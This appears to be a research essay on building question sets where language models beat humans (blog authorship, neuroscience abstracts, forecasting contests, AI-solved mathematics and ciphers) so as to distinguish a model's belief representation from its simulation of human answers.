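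Lechner and colleagues give a general reason to expect little from problems like factoring. They start from the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical device that computes. An AI system is such a device, however intelligent. They conclude that even a superhuman intelligence is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

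Some AI systems do seem to solve such problems. Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They attribute its success to having learnt something about the proteins that occur in nature, which are far from the worst cases. They think an AI system's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in knowing facts about the world that people haven't learnt.

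The argument also requires the assumption that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, even on a quantum computer. Most experts believe this, but the thesis alone doesn't imply it. Nor does the argument apply directly to factoring, which is probably not NP-hard and which a large quantum computer could do quickly. Learning from examples doesn't help with factoring because the primes are chosen at random, so a model could see a billion factored numbers and still know almost nothing about the factors of the next one.

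A lot of ordinary computation is also too long for a person but easy for a computer, and a model might have an advantage there without having learnt any new facts. But a single pass through the model goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on earlier ones, as they do in long division. A pass is much better suited to combining many weak clues at once, which is most of what recognising a writer from hundreds of small habits involves.

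So it seems better to look for questions whose answers someone has recorded or measured, about things that follow patterns and that the model has seen many examples of. The two unsigned book reviews fit this description.

The size sweep still works for such questions, but here size means the amount of evidence, and more evidence makes the question easier. The model and the readers would both be guessing if they saw only ten words from each review, while a patient reader given many pages by each reviewer might notice a favourite phrase. We would start with long excerpts and shorten them until readers do no better than chance. If the model is still well above chance at that length, we have a usable range of lengths. If it drops to chance before the readers do, this kind of question won't work for that model.

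The same controls also apply here. Two reviews of cookery books may seem to be by the same writer because both use cooking terms, much as the last digits of N can reveal an answer. Two reviews by different writers should therefore be as close to each other in subject and date as two reviews by the same writer.

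## Looking for questions answered by records and later events

We can check a model's answers to some questions without working them out ourselves, because the correct answer is already recorded, as in the magazine's payment book, or will be known by a certain date, as with next year's election results.

To build such questions, we start with a record, which should come from someone who knew the answer directly, such as the clerk who paid the reviewers. If a reader inferred the answer from the text, the record is just another human answer. We then hide the recorded fact and anything that gives it away, such as a signature. Future events don't need hiding, as long as the outcome comes after the model's training cutoff. Next, we balance the answers. The easiest way is to show two items, only one of which has the recorded attribute, and ask which one has it, putting the right item first half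 the time. Finally, we measure the model's accuracy a and the humans' accuracy h on the same questions.

### Which of two bloggers is a man

The clearest example is the blogger task from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The researchers used it to test Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples without being given any answers. ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score

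U = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and P is the probability the model gives that label after seeing the other examples with their labels. I is the number of contradictions between labels, and α is a weight between 20 and 50. The sum is high when the labels follow one pattern the model recognises. Giving every example the same label would also make the sum high, so the score subtracts I.

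There are far too many combinations of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some that lower the score, mostly early on, so that it doesn't get stuck.

The task was to judge which of two blog posts was more likely to have been written by a man. Each pair had one post by a man and one by a woman, taken from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a public collection in which bloggers reported their own gender. The only contradiction to avoid was labelling post A as more likely than post B and also B as more likely than A.

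Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, got 60% of 100 test pairs right and 53.8% of another 48. Meta's open Llama models reached 79.7% with the labels from ICM and 80.5% with the true labels. So the model's accuracy, a, is about 0.80, and the humans' accuracy, h, is about 0.60.

Labels that follow what readers would guess are also coherent, and ICM's score doesn't rule them out. If ICM had settled on those labels, its accuracy would probably have been closer to 60%.

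The models gave their answer as a single label, without written reasoning. But they had learned the task from other labelled pairs, and a model probed with a bare question wouldn't have those. On three other tasks, Llama models that saw no examples often did no better than chance, so examples can matter a lot. They may matter less on the blogger task. Llama reached 77% when the researchers trained it on labels that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced without examples, so GPT-4o must have been able to answer most of the questions from the posts alone.

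The researchers also designed a task on which ICM had to fail. They had a model write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the word "sun", and always labeled that one as better. Llama was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The recorded answers were perfectly reliable, but the model had no way of knowing that they depended on the word "sun". The same would happen if we asked which of two poems won a prize whose only judge had an unusual taste. Adding the judge's rule to the question wouldn't help, because people could then answer it too.

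### What a recorded answer is worth

The labels come from what the bloggers wrote about themselves, which nobody checked. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that scores 80% is actually right about 83% of the time, so random errors do little harm. Deliberate deception does more harm, because a man who poses as a woman on his blog will try to write the way readers expect a woman to write. The label then matches what readers believe, and a belief feature that correctly identifies him as a man is marked wrong. This is probably rare among bloggers, but it could be common in records where people have something to gain, such as dating profiles.

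Stereotypes are a bigger problem. If one post is about football and the other about make-up, the model and the readers will make the same guess for the same reason, so the question can't separate the two features. As with the reviews, pairing posts on the same subject would be better, though it would probably lower both a and h.

Even then, a third candidate, a feature for how masculine a text sounds, might do well. It can match the labels 80% of the time while being unrelated to truth. Ruling it out requires questions about recorded facts other than gender, such as which of two letters is older or which of two recipes comes from further north.

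The corpus and its answers have also been public since 2006, so a model might have memorised some of them. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't have Llama's training data. Someone with a computer could train a simple classifier on word counts from the corpus, so the 60% figure describes only people who read the posts and guess.

### Predicting the next word

The oldest case of a model beating people on recorded answers is next-token prediction, the task that language models are trained for. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web pages one token at a time and guess the next token. Each guess could be checked against the page immediately. People were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters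 beat every participant. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap arises because tokens are often word fragments, which people aren't used to. When the researchers counted only whole words, which made up 62% of the tokens, the gap shrank considerably. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap, because similar models did about equally well on text from their training data and on text they had never seen.

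Questions about the next word in a text are a poor way to choose a belief feature, even though a model answers them in a single pass and there are as many of them as there are words on the web. Every language model computes how likely each next token is, so a feature that encodes this probability would do at least as well on these questions as one that represents whether the sentence "the next word is *river*" is true. We would then have picked out the model's prediction of text, which we are trying to distinguish from its beliefs.

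### Predicting the results of experiments

Experimental results are closer to what we need because they are facts about the world that even specialists can't always guess. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Experts wrote a second version of each abstract, changing the result (for example, by swapping the roles of two brain regions) but not the background or methods. The task was to pick the original in each pair.

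On average, 171 neuroscientists got 63.4% right. The figure rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on that abstract. The language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted one as its choice, so the models didn't write any answers or reasoning.

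Luo and colleagues made several checks that anyone building a question set could copy. The models did much worse when given only the sentences with the changed result, so their accuracy didn't come just from signs of clumsy editing. They did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. They might have done better on the early ones if earlier drafts had been in their training data. The abstracts that were difficult for people were mostly different from those that were difficult for the models (a rank correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models).

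There are two reasons to think h is higher than 0.63 here. First, 63.4% is the average for individuals, and the majority of a large group may do much better. Second, a model reading an abstract is predicting what its author wrote, and the author knew the result, so a feature for "what the author of this abstract would write" would be right as often as the belief feature. We could avoid the second problem by describing a study still under way and asking what it will find, but we would have to wait months for the answer.

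A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on these abstracts. It concludes that language models are general pattern learners, whether or not the input looks like human language. The models seem to use patterns that people miss, which is encouraging for finding questions that humans can't answer. The result is less encouraging for the belief feature, because a model can predict one abstract better than another without representing any claim about the brain as true.

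The 200 abstracts can no longer serve as a test, because models trained in 2026 have probably read them. New articles appear all the time, but many are posted as preprints long before a journal publishes them, so the preprint date determines whether a model could have read them.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They described two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and asked which one did better on most of the benchmarks in a published article. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it summaries of related articles found by a search. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

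For 45 of the pairs, all about language processing, five experts per topic also made predictions, spending about nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the system's lead could be due to chance. If its errors were independent of the experts', the two would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the system right on about 15 and the experts on about 8. If coin flips decided those 23 pairs, one side would lead by at least that much about a fifth of the time.

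The number of questions needed also depends heavily on the choice of humans. When Wen and colleagues used only the best expert on each topic, human accuracy rose to 60%. Choosing between the two features would take about 46 questions with h = 0.489, but about 550 with h = 0.60. The 0.60 is somewhat too high because the researchers picked the best experts by their scores on these same pairs.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 got only 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did little better. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed, so a model that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%. The untrained models may therefore have known more than their scores suggest. After training, the model gave its answer directly. Training it to write out its reasoning first brought accuracy back down to 48%. The model could answer in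 a single pass, but only after training on thousands of verified answers and with search results in its prompt.

Some of these pairs are close to ideal questions. Mathematical complexity often misled the experts, who did badly on pairs in which the more mathematical idea lost, but it did not mislead the trained model. If we used only such pairs, however, a feature for "the less mathematical idea" would be enough to get every question right. We would need equally many pairs in which the more mathematical idea won, and on those the experts' bias leads them to the right answer.

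These answers need careful checking even though they are published. A language model extracted them from the tables, and human checkers found errors in 11% of a sample. After four rounds of corrections, 2.5% were still wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) instead took its answers from a public website of benchmark results, shortly before the site shut down. Because online records can disappear like this, anyone who relies on one should keep a copy.

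### Forecasting contests in 2026

Questions about future events have a great advantage because nobody can have looked up the answers. A model could still simulate somebody writing about an event a year later, but it could base that person's knowledge only on its own forecast. However, these questions have become much harder to use over the past year, because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans.

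In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI system had won the contest before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows that the best human was close behind on 20 August, with 621 points to the leading bot's 661, and that bots held five of the top ten places.

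Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the Cup, also compares bots directly with professional forecasters. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The answers became known within weeks or months. Metaculus reports that the bots trailed by 1.25 points per question (95% confidence interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead). A year earlier, they had trailed by 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points in the following round, a statistical tie (p = 0.935).

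These contests score probabilities instead of counting right answers, so we can't get a and h from their scores. But if the two teams forecast about equally well, a and h are probably about equal too, at least when h stands for a team of professionals. For an ordinary person, h would be lower.

Taking this from an older comparison would be wrong. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute compared recent models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predictions, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their predictions in a single round in 2024. The objection seems fair, since nobody knows how the same people would have done on the 2026 questions.

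We also can't learn much from the bots' forecasts about what a model knows in a single pass. The winner of the spring round searched the news in several ways at once, had models read the results, and combined several runs. Even Metaculus's own simple bots get a news summary and have to write down how the question might turn out either way before giving a probability. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. To test a single pass, we would have to switch off both search and reasoning, and the model might then fall well behind the professionals.

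There may also be a limit to how high a can get. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian reprint of an *Economist* article, asks whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can pass. If an event has a 70% chance of happening given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster who says "yes" will be wrong 30% of the time. Both features then lose accuracy for a reason unrelated to what the model knows.

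### Why thousands of questions do not make up for a small lead

The following table compares the cases. The number of questions is the average needed to reach odds of 99 to 1 if one feature is as accurate as the model in each test, the other is as accurate as the people, and the two err independently.

| Question | a | h | Questions needed | Source of the answer | Wait | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
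| Which blogger is a man? | 0.80 | 0.60 | 23 | The bloggers' own statements | None | Directly, after labelled examples |
| What is the next token? (2022) | 0.56 | 0.29 | 15 | The rest of the text | None | Single pass |
| Which neuroscience result is real? | 0.81 | 0.63 | 28 | Published article | None once published | No written reasoning |
| Which AI method works better? | 0.64 | 0.49 | 46 | Published tables | None once published | Directly, after training and a search |
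| What will happen? (2026) | about equal to h | about equal to a | Out of reach | The event | Weeks to months | After search and reasoning |

Forecasting questions are easy to produce in large numbers, and a large set can make up for a small lead. If the belief feature is right 81% of the time and the human-answer feature 80%, we would need about 7,200 questions to detect the difference. The spring contest had about 300 in four months, so collecting that many at the same rate would take eight years. The number falls to about 1,100 if the features disagree on only 5% of the questions and the belief feature is right on 60% of those. Someone who writes questions automatically could produce that many.

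But adding questions reduces only the effect of luck, not the effect of errors that consistently favour one side. Wrong labels that all favour the human-answer feature cancel the lead once they affect (a − h)/2 of all the questions. For a lead of one point, that is one question in two hundred, and even the carefully checked answers about AI research were wrong five times as often.

We also have to be sure that the belief feature is the more accurate one. The human that the model simulates may be slightly better than the people we tested. That doesn't matter much if the belief feature leads by 20 points, but if it leads by one point, the other feature may be more accurate, and thousands of questions would then make us almost certain of the wrong feature.

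The outcome can even depend on how we compare the scores. In the spring contest, the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. If each question had been a coin flip, a majority at least that large for either side would occur only about 1% of the time. Yet the average scores were almost equal, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the two teams had been our two candidates, we would have confidently picked the professionals by counting wins but found no difference by comparing averages.

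It is therefore better to look for a small group of questions on which the model has a large lead. An overall lead of one point might come entirely from one kind of question that makes up 5% of the set, where the model leads by 20 points. About 23 questions of that kind could be enough, as in the blogger task. To find out whether such a kind exists, we can compare the model with people on one batch of questions, sorted by kind before anyone knows the answers. We then have to confirm the model's lead on the best-looking kind with a new batch, as with the sizes in the sweep.

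## Looking for questions in mathematics, computation and codes

Mathematics and codebreaking seem good places to look for questions on which models have a large lead over people. In 2026, AI models solved problems in both fields that people had failed to solve for decades or centuries. The answers are also unusually easy to verify, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and anyone who has the key can check a decoded message.

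### What models solved in 2026

In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, about a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, single cases that refute a general claim.

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Again, about a fifth of the results (78) were counterexamples.

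On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on one line. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

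The First Proof project tests models under more controlled conditions on ten research problems set by mathematicians. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on the second round, in June. The best system got six or seven problems essentially right, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five. Some wrong answers cost almost $1,000 in computation.

In the autumn, people also used general-purpose models to read dozens of old ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

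### When experts already expected the answer

People may be able to guess the answer to a problem that nobody could solve. Most number theorists believed the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof. If we ask whether it is true, the belief feature and the human-answer feature will both indicate "yes".

One of OpenAI's papers proved that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians were astonished in October that a model could prove this. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". But the statement itself was no surprise to anyone who believed the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the zeros at real part 1/2.

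Suppose the belief feature is right about 99% of famous conjectures and the human-answer feature about 95%. The expected evidence per question is then

(0.99 − 0.95) · log₂[0.99 × 0.05 / (0.95 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.1 bits

so odds of 99 to 1 take about 70 questions. The 32 problems in djbinder's count would give only about 3 bits, or odds of roughly 8 to 1.

Conjectures that turned out to be false give far more information. If six of the 32 questions are of this kind, with a = 0.95 and h = 0.20, those six alone give about 28 bits. There were several candidates in 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture in May. Paul Erdős had guessed in 1946 roughly how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and his guess was too low. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, lists two more conjectures refuted in July,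 the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) mentions a way to compute Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than the n log n steps that many computer scientists thought necessary.

| Question | What an expert would probably have said in 2025 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
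| Is the unit distance conjecture true? | Yes | No |
| Can a Fourier transform take fewer than about n log n steps? | No | Yes |
| Does a certain unread cipher contain the word "supreme"? | No idea | Depends on the cipher |

If we used only refuted conjectures, a contrarian feature that labels every famous conjecture false would be right every time. We therefore need an equal number of conjectures that turned out to be true. The contrarian feature gets these wrong, though they do little to separate the belief feature from the human-answer feature.

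The way people pose a problem can also reveal the answer. If the task is to prove a statement, the statement is almost certainly true. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids this by stating 68 open Erdős problems in Lean and asking models to prove or disprove each one. Most of Epoch AI's other open problems ask for an object that a program can check, such as a curve with many rational points. Finding the object shows that it exists, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists, so these problems only supply positive answers.

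### Turning one solved problem into several questions

A solution often settles more than the main question, and people may have had no opinion about the details. Suppose mathematicians know that the largest possible set of points with some property has between 30 and 45 points, and a model then proves that it has exactly 37. Few people would have predicted 37 over 36 or 38. We can turn a result like this into yes/no questions as follows.

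1. List the facts that the solution establishes, such as exact values, constants or the words of a message.
2. Cross out the facts that people would have guessed, and those that depend on an arbitrary choice.
3. For each remaining fact, write a false version that looks equally plausible, and verify that it is false.
4. Use the true version in half of the questions and the false version in the other half.
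5. Record which problem each question came from.

The second step can eliminate almost every candidate question. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the places. Until this year, 668 by 668 was the smallest possible size for which nobody had found one. Epoch AI has provisionally credited AI with a solution, announced in August. Questions about the table's 446,224 individual entries, such as "Is the entry in row 17, column 40 a +1?", don't work, because reversing all the signs in a row gives another valid table. The answer therefore depends on which table someone happened to publish. The only question left is whether such a table exists, and most experts expected that it does.

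Constants need the same care. The 7/8 in OpenAI's theorem is the bound that its method of proof gave. If a question asked whether 7/8 is the exact limit for the zeros, the correct answer would be "no", since they all lie at 1/2.

### How many of the questions are independent

The set of points could have any of 16 sizes, so four well-chosen yes/no questions determine the answer. "Is it at least 38?" and "Is it odd?" could be two of them, because each splits the 16 values in half. Suppose the belief feature has the right value for 80% of such problems and a random value for the rest, while the human-answer feature always has a random value. One question then gives 1.3 bits. Four independent questions from four problems would give 5.1 bits, and four about the same problem give 4.5. The loss is small because the human-answer feature still has to match all four answers by chance.

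It is much larger if people share an expectation. Suppose everybody thinks the answer is 30, and we ask whether it is more than 30, more than 31, and so on up to 36. A feature that has the right value then beats the human-answer feature seven times, all because of the same human mistake. With the earlier method for unknown accuracies, seven wins would give odds of 255 to 1, while one win would give only 3 to 1.

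All these questions also share a label, so if the proof is wrong and the largest set has 38 points, several answers are wrong together. The safest approach is to count each problem once, as a win for whichever candidate gets more of its questions right. Extra questions about the same problem still help, because they make a guessing feature less likely to win.

### Questions from a decoded message

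An unread cipher is attractive because people may have no idea what it says, although they may be able to guess the general subject. Church's letter describes the positions of French and allied troops, and a historian of the 1809 campaign could guess some of those positions.

In 1653, the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart ended a book with two lines of 32 numbers each. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 found a rule that turns them into text. The numbers in each line match, in order, the 32 numbered paragraphs just before the cipher. Each number gives the position of a word in its paragraph, and the first letters of these words spell out a rhyming couplet asking God to make Charles II the supreme ruler.

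Urquhart was a committed royalist, so a historian might well guess that the couplet mentions the king, but would be less likely to guess that it contains "supreme", "uphold", "ruler", "make" and "land". We can pair each of these words with one that isn't in the couplet but that Urquhart used about equally often elsewhere. That gives ten questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no", though the answers all depend on whether the reading is right.

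Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a rough estimate of how much text rules out a lucky reading. It is the number of bits needed to specify the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which is about 3.2 bits per letter for English. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, or about 88 bits, so around 28 letters should be enough. Even if the model had tried a million different rules for Urquhart's cipher, that would add only 20 bits, and the couplet has 64 letters, so a wrong rule would almost certainly have given gibberish.

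This assumes that the rule gives the reported letters. Readers' comments on Schneier on Security (2026), a security blog, link to a claimed refutation, and Jaff mentions that one letter comes out right only if two Latin words count as one. Anyone with the book can check this by counting words. Until someone independent does, the couplet shouldn't serve as a trusted label.

Small corrections can make a decoding much less convincing. Fable 5.1 also decoded a longer cipher by Urquhart, with 285 numbers. Nine letters made no sense, and 44 others came from words one to three places away from the positions given by the numbers. If we can choose among seven neighbouring words, and 8% of words start with the letter we want, we will find a match by chance about 44% of the time. It would be better to write questions only about the parts where the numbers match exactly. For the same reason, Jaff had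 told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers.

### The timing problem

None of these answers came from a single pass. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. Urquhart's couplet took 176,000 tokens and 44 minutes. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives models up to a million output tokens for each attempt at an open problem. Even the smallest of these figures represents far more computation than a model does while reading a question.

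So if we probe a model before it reasons, its activations may contain nothing about the answer. For the refuted conjectures, they may even favor the wrong answer. A model trained before May 2026 learned from decades of papers that treated the unit distance conjecture as probably true, so its belief feature would probably have indicated "true" as well. Both features would then have been wrong, and the six questions that seemed to provide 28 bits would have provided none.

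A model might still have better hunches than people do. We could test this on the 68 Erdős problems by recording the model's single-pass answers and experts' guesses now, then checking both against proofs and disproofs as they appear. If the model were right 80% of the time and the experts 60%, about 23 solved problems would be enough to choose between the two features. But the problems that get solved first may be unusual, for example because their answers are easier to guess.

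After the model has reasoned, the solution is in the text, so both features may give the right answer. For example, anyone who reads the decoded couplet can see whether it contains "supreme".

There is a useful moment in between, when the model has read an argument that people can't judge but no verdict on it.

| What the model has read | Belief feature | Human-answer feature |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Usually a guess or the common expectation | The common expectation |
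| The question and a difficult argument | Right if the model can judge the argument | A guess if people can't judge it |
| The question, the argument and a checker's verdict | Right | Right |

The question should be whether the argument is valid, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. Half of the arguments should contain an error, so that a reader who trusts every AI-written proof would be right only half the time. A feature that represents the text's conclusion would also give the right answer only half the time.

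It is probably better to create flawed arguments by changing one step of a correct proof, and confirming that the changed step is wrong, than to use a model's own mistakes. Experts changed the results of neuroscience abstracts in much the same way. Models' own flawed arguments are easy to find, since the First Proof systems produced a great many and OpenAI's model presumably produced thousands on the problems it failed to solve. But a model may have made a mistake because it couldn't recognise it as one, and its belief feature would then indicate that the argument is valid.

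A full proof may also be too long for the model's context. Epoch AI lets models compress their earlier work when they run out of context, so late in a long attempt, the model may be reading a summary instead of the argument. Single steps are more promising, because Villuri and colleagues' small model could often tell in a single pass whether a conclusion followed from a few premises. We could give the model the definitions and earlier results that a step depends on, and ask whether the step follows. If the model does no better than chance, we can use easier steps, as in the size sweep.

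### Proofs that people can check but not follow

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of an argument that people can't judge by reading. Alpöge released it as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

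The certification involved four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that set theory is sound.

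A label from this process doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the argument plausible. The third check matters as much as the others, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement could give us the wrong label. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

Certification doesn't make the Riemann hypothesis itself a better question, because people can know that a theorem is true without following its proof. Once they know that the checkers accepted the proof, they will answer "yes" when asked whether the hypothesis is true.

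The intermediate results are more interesting, because a proof of this length contains a huge number of lemmas (small theorems), and hardly anyone can have an opinion on most of them. We could take a lemma that some quantity is always less than 12, change the 12 to 11, and ask whether the new statement is true. It might still be true, since the quantity may never exceed 10. We would therefore need a Lean proof that it is false, and would have to drop the question if we couldn't find one.

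The questions shouldn't mention where the lemmas come from, because a statement from an accepted proof is obviously true. The people we test shouldn't have Lean, because they could use it to look for a proof. Many lemmas will also be easy to guess. For example, if a lemma says that a complicated function is continuous, people may guess correctly that it is, so lemmas with exact numbers are probably a better choice.

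Because the code is public, later models may learn these lemmas from it. News of famous results spreads even faster. According to Fortune (2026), Alpöge's post about an AI solution to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem since 1939, got more than 20 million views in about two days. Anyone who wants questions that stay useful would have to write new lemmas, prove or disprove them in Lean, and keep the proofs offline.

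## Estimating how many such questions exist for current models

Before anyone spends months on magazine archives or Lean proofs, it is worth estimating how common usable questions are there. We can express the size of the overlap as a share:

size = (usable questions in a stated source) / (all questions in that source)

The number of such questions depends on where they come from, which humans try to answer them, and the conditions each side works under. For example, the source might be every pair of unsigned reviews that one magazine printed in twenty years. The humans might be ordinary readers with ten minutes and no computer, and the model might have to answer in a single pass.

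No single number gives the share of all questions that are usable, because nobody can list all questions or say how much each kind should count. Someone could write a million sums like "Is 7 + 5 equal to 12?" and bring the share close to zero without changing the number of usable questions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had a milder version of this problem when it updated its set of test tasks. It acknowledges that the new set slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, and says the update showed the importance of defining the distribution of tasks.

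### How to estimate the share

We draw questions at random from the whole source and try to find a trusted label for each. We give the questions that have one to the model and to people under the stated conditions, then count how often the model was right and the people were wrong.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we draw 400 pairs of reviews from a source of 10,000, and the payment book lists the authors for 300 of those pairs. We ask the model and a group of readers whether the same person wrote both reviews, and use the majority answer for the readers.

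| Invented results for 300 pairs | Readers right | Readers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 190 | 50 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 20 |

Luck distorts the count of 50 usable questions in both directions. The model got some of the 50 right by guessing. The count also misses some questions where the model knows the answer and the readers guess. The readers are right on half of these, and those questions end up among the 190.

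We can correct for this if we assume that anyone who doesn't know an answer has an independent 50% chance of getting it right. When neither side knows, "only the model is right" is as likely as "both are wrong". Both were wrong on 20 questions, so about 20 of the 50 were probably luck. The other 30 are half of the questions on which only the model knew the answer, so the estimate is

usable questions ≈ 2 × (50 − 20) = 60

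or 15% of the 400. The 100 pairs without a label stay in the total, because the source contains such pairs too. The 95% margin of error is

2 × 1.96 × √(50 + 20 − 30²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.08

so the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%.

With open questions, such as who wrote a review, lucky guesses are rare enough to ignore. If a model answered 60 of 400 such questions correctly, the estimated share it can answer would be 15%, with a margin of 3.5 points. Getting the same precision with yes/no questions would take more than five times as many questions.

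The correction doubles the error rate because it assumes that readers guess when they don't know the answer, and so get half of those questions wrong. Readers with a misconception get all the questions it affects wrong, so doubling their errors overstates the share.

This estimate helps us choose a source because it shows roughly how many questions we would have to draw, although it doesn't identify which of the 50 questions are usable. If 15% of a source's questions are usable, we have to draw about 130 to expect 20 usable ones, and if 1% are, we have to draw 2,000.

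### When the sample contains no usable question

Suppose we ask the model 300 open questions and find none that only it can answer. If the true share of such questions is p, the chance of finding none in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With n = 300, the share could still be as high as about 1%.

A source of 10,000 questions could therefore still contain 100 usable ones, which would be plenty for choosing between two candidates. To be fairly sure that it contains fewer than 20, we would need a sample of about 1,500 with no usable questions. The rule also requires a random sample, so we could infer little about the rest of the source from 300 failures on questions that a colleague happened to think of.

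### Two studies that come close to measuring it

A full measurement would need a random sample from a stated source, single-pass answers, a clearly described group of people, and labels that don't depend on human opinion. Nobody seems to have combined all of these yet.

The closest attempt is in *The Shared Word*, for which van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles with three clues that all point to the same word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession point to "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for a lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles and scored 54.0% on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.9% with reasoning switched off and 88.8% with it set to the maximum.

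There were 43 puzzles, out of 200, that none of the three speakers solved. Without reasoning, Sol solved 46.5% of these, or about 20 puzzles, which is 10% of all 200 (plus or minus about four points). With reasoning, it solved 72.5% of them, or about 16% of all 200 (plus or minus about five points).

But three people are too few to show that humans can't solve a puzzle. Of the puzzles, 43 were solved by none of the speakers, 47 by one, 53 by two and 57 by all three. We would expect roughly equal groups like these if the puzzles' difficulty were spread evenly, from puzzles nobody can solve to puzzles everybody can. In that case, a fourth speaker would solve about a fifth of the 43. Even if 20 people had failed to solve a puzzle, the next person would have about a 1 in 22 chance of solving it.

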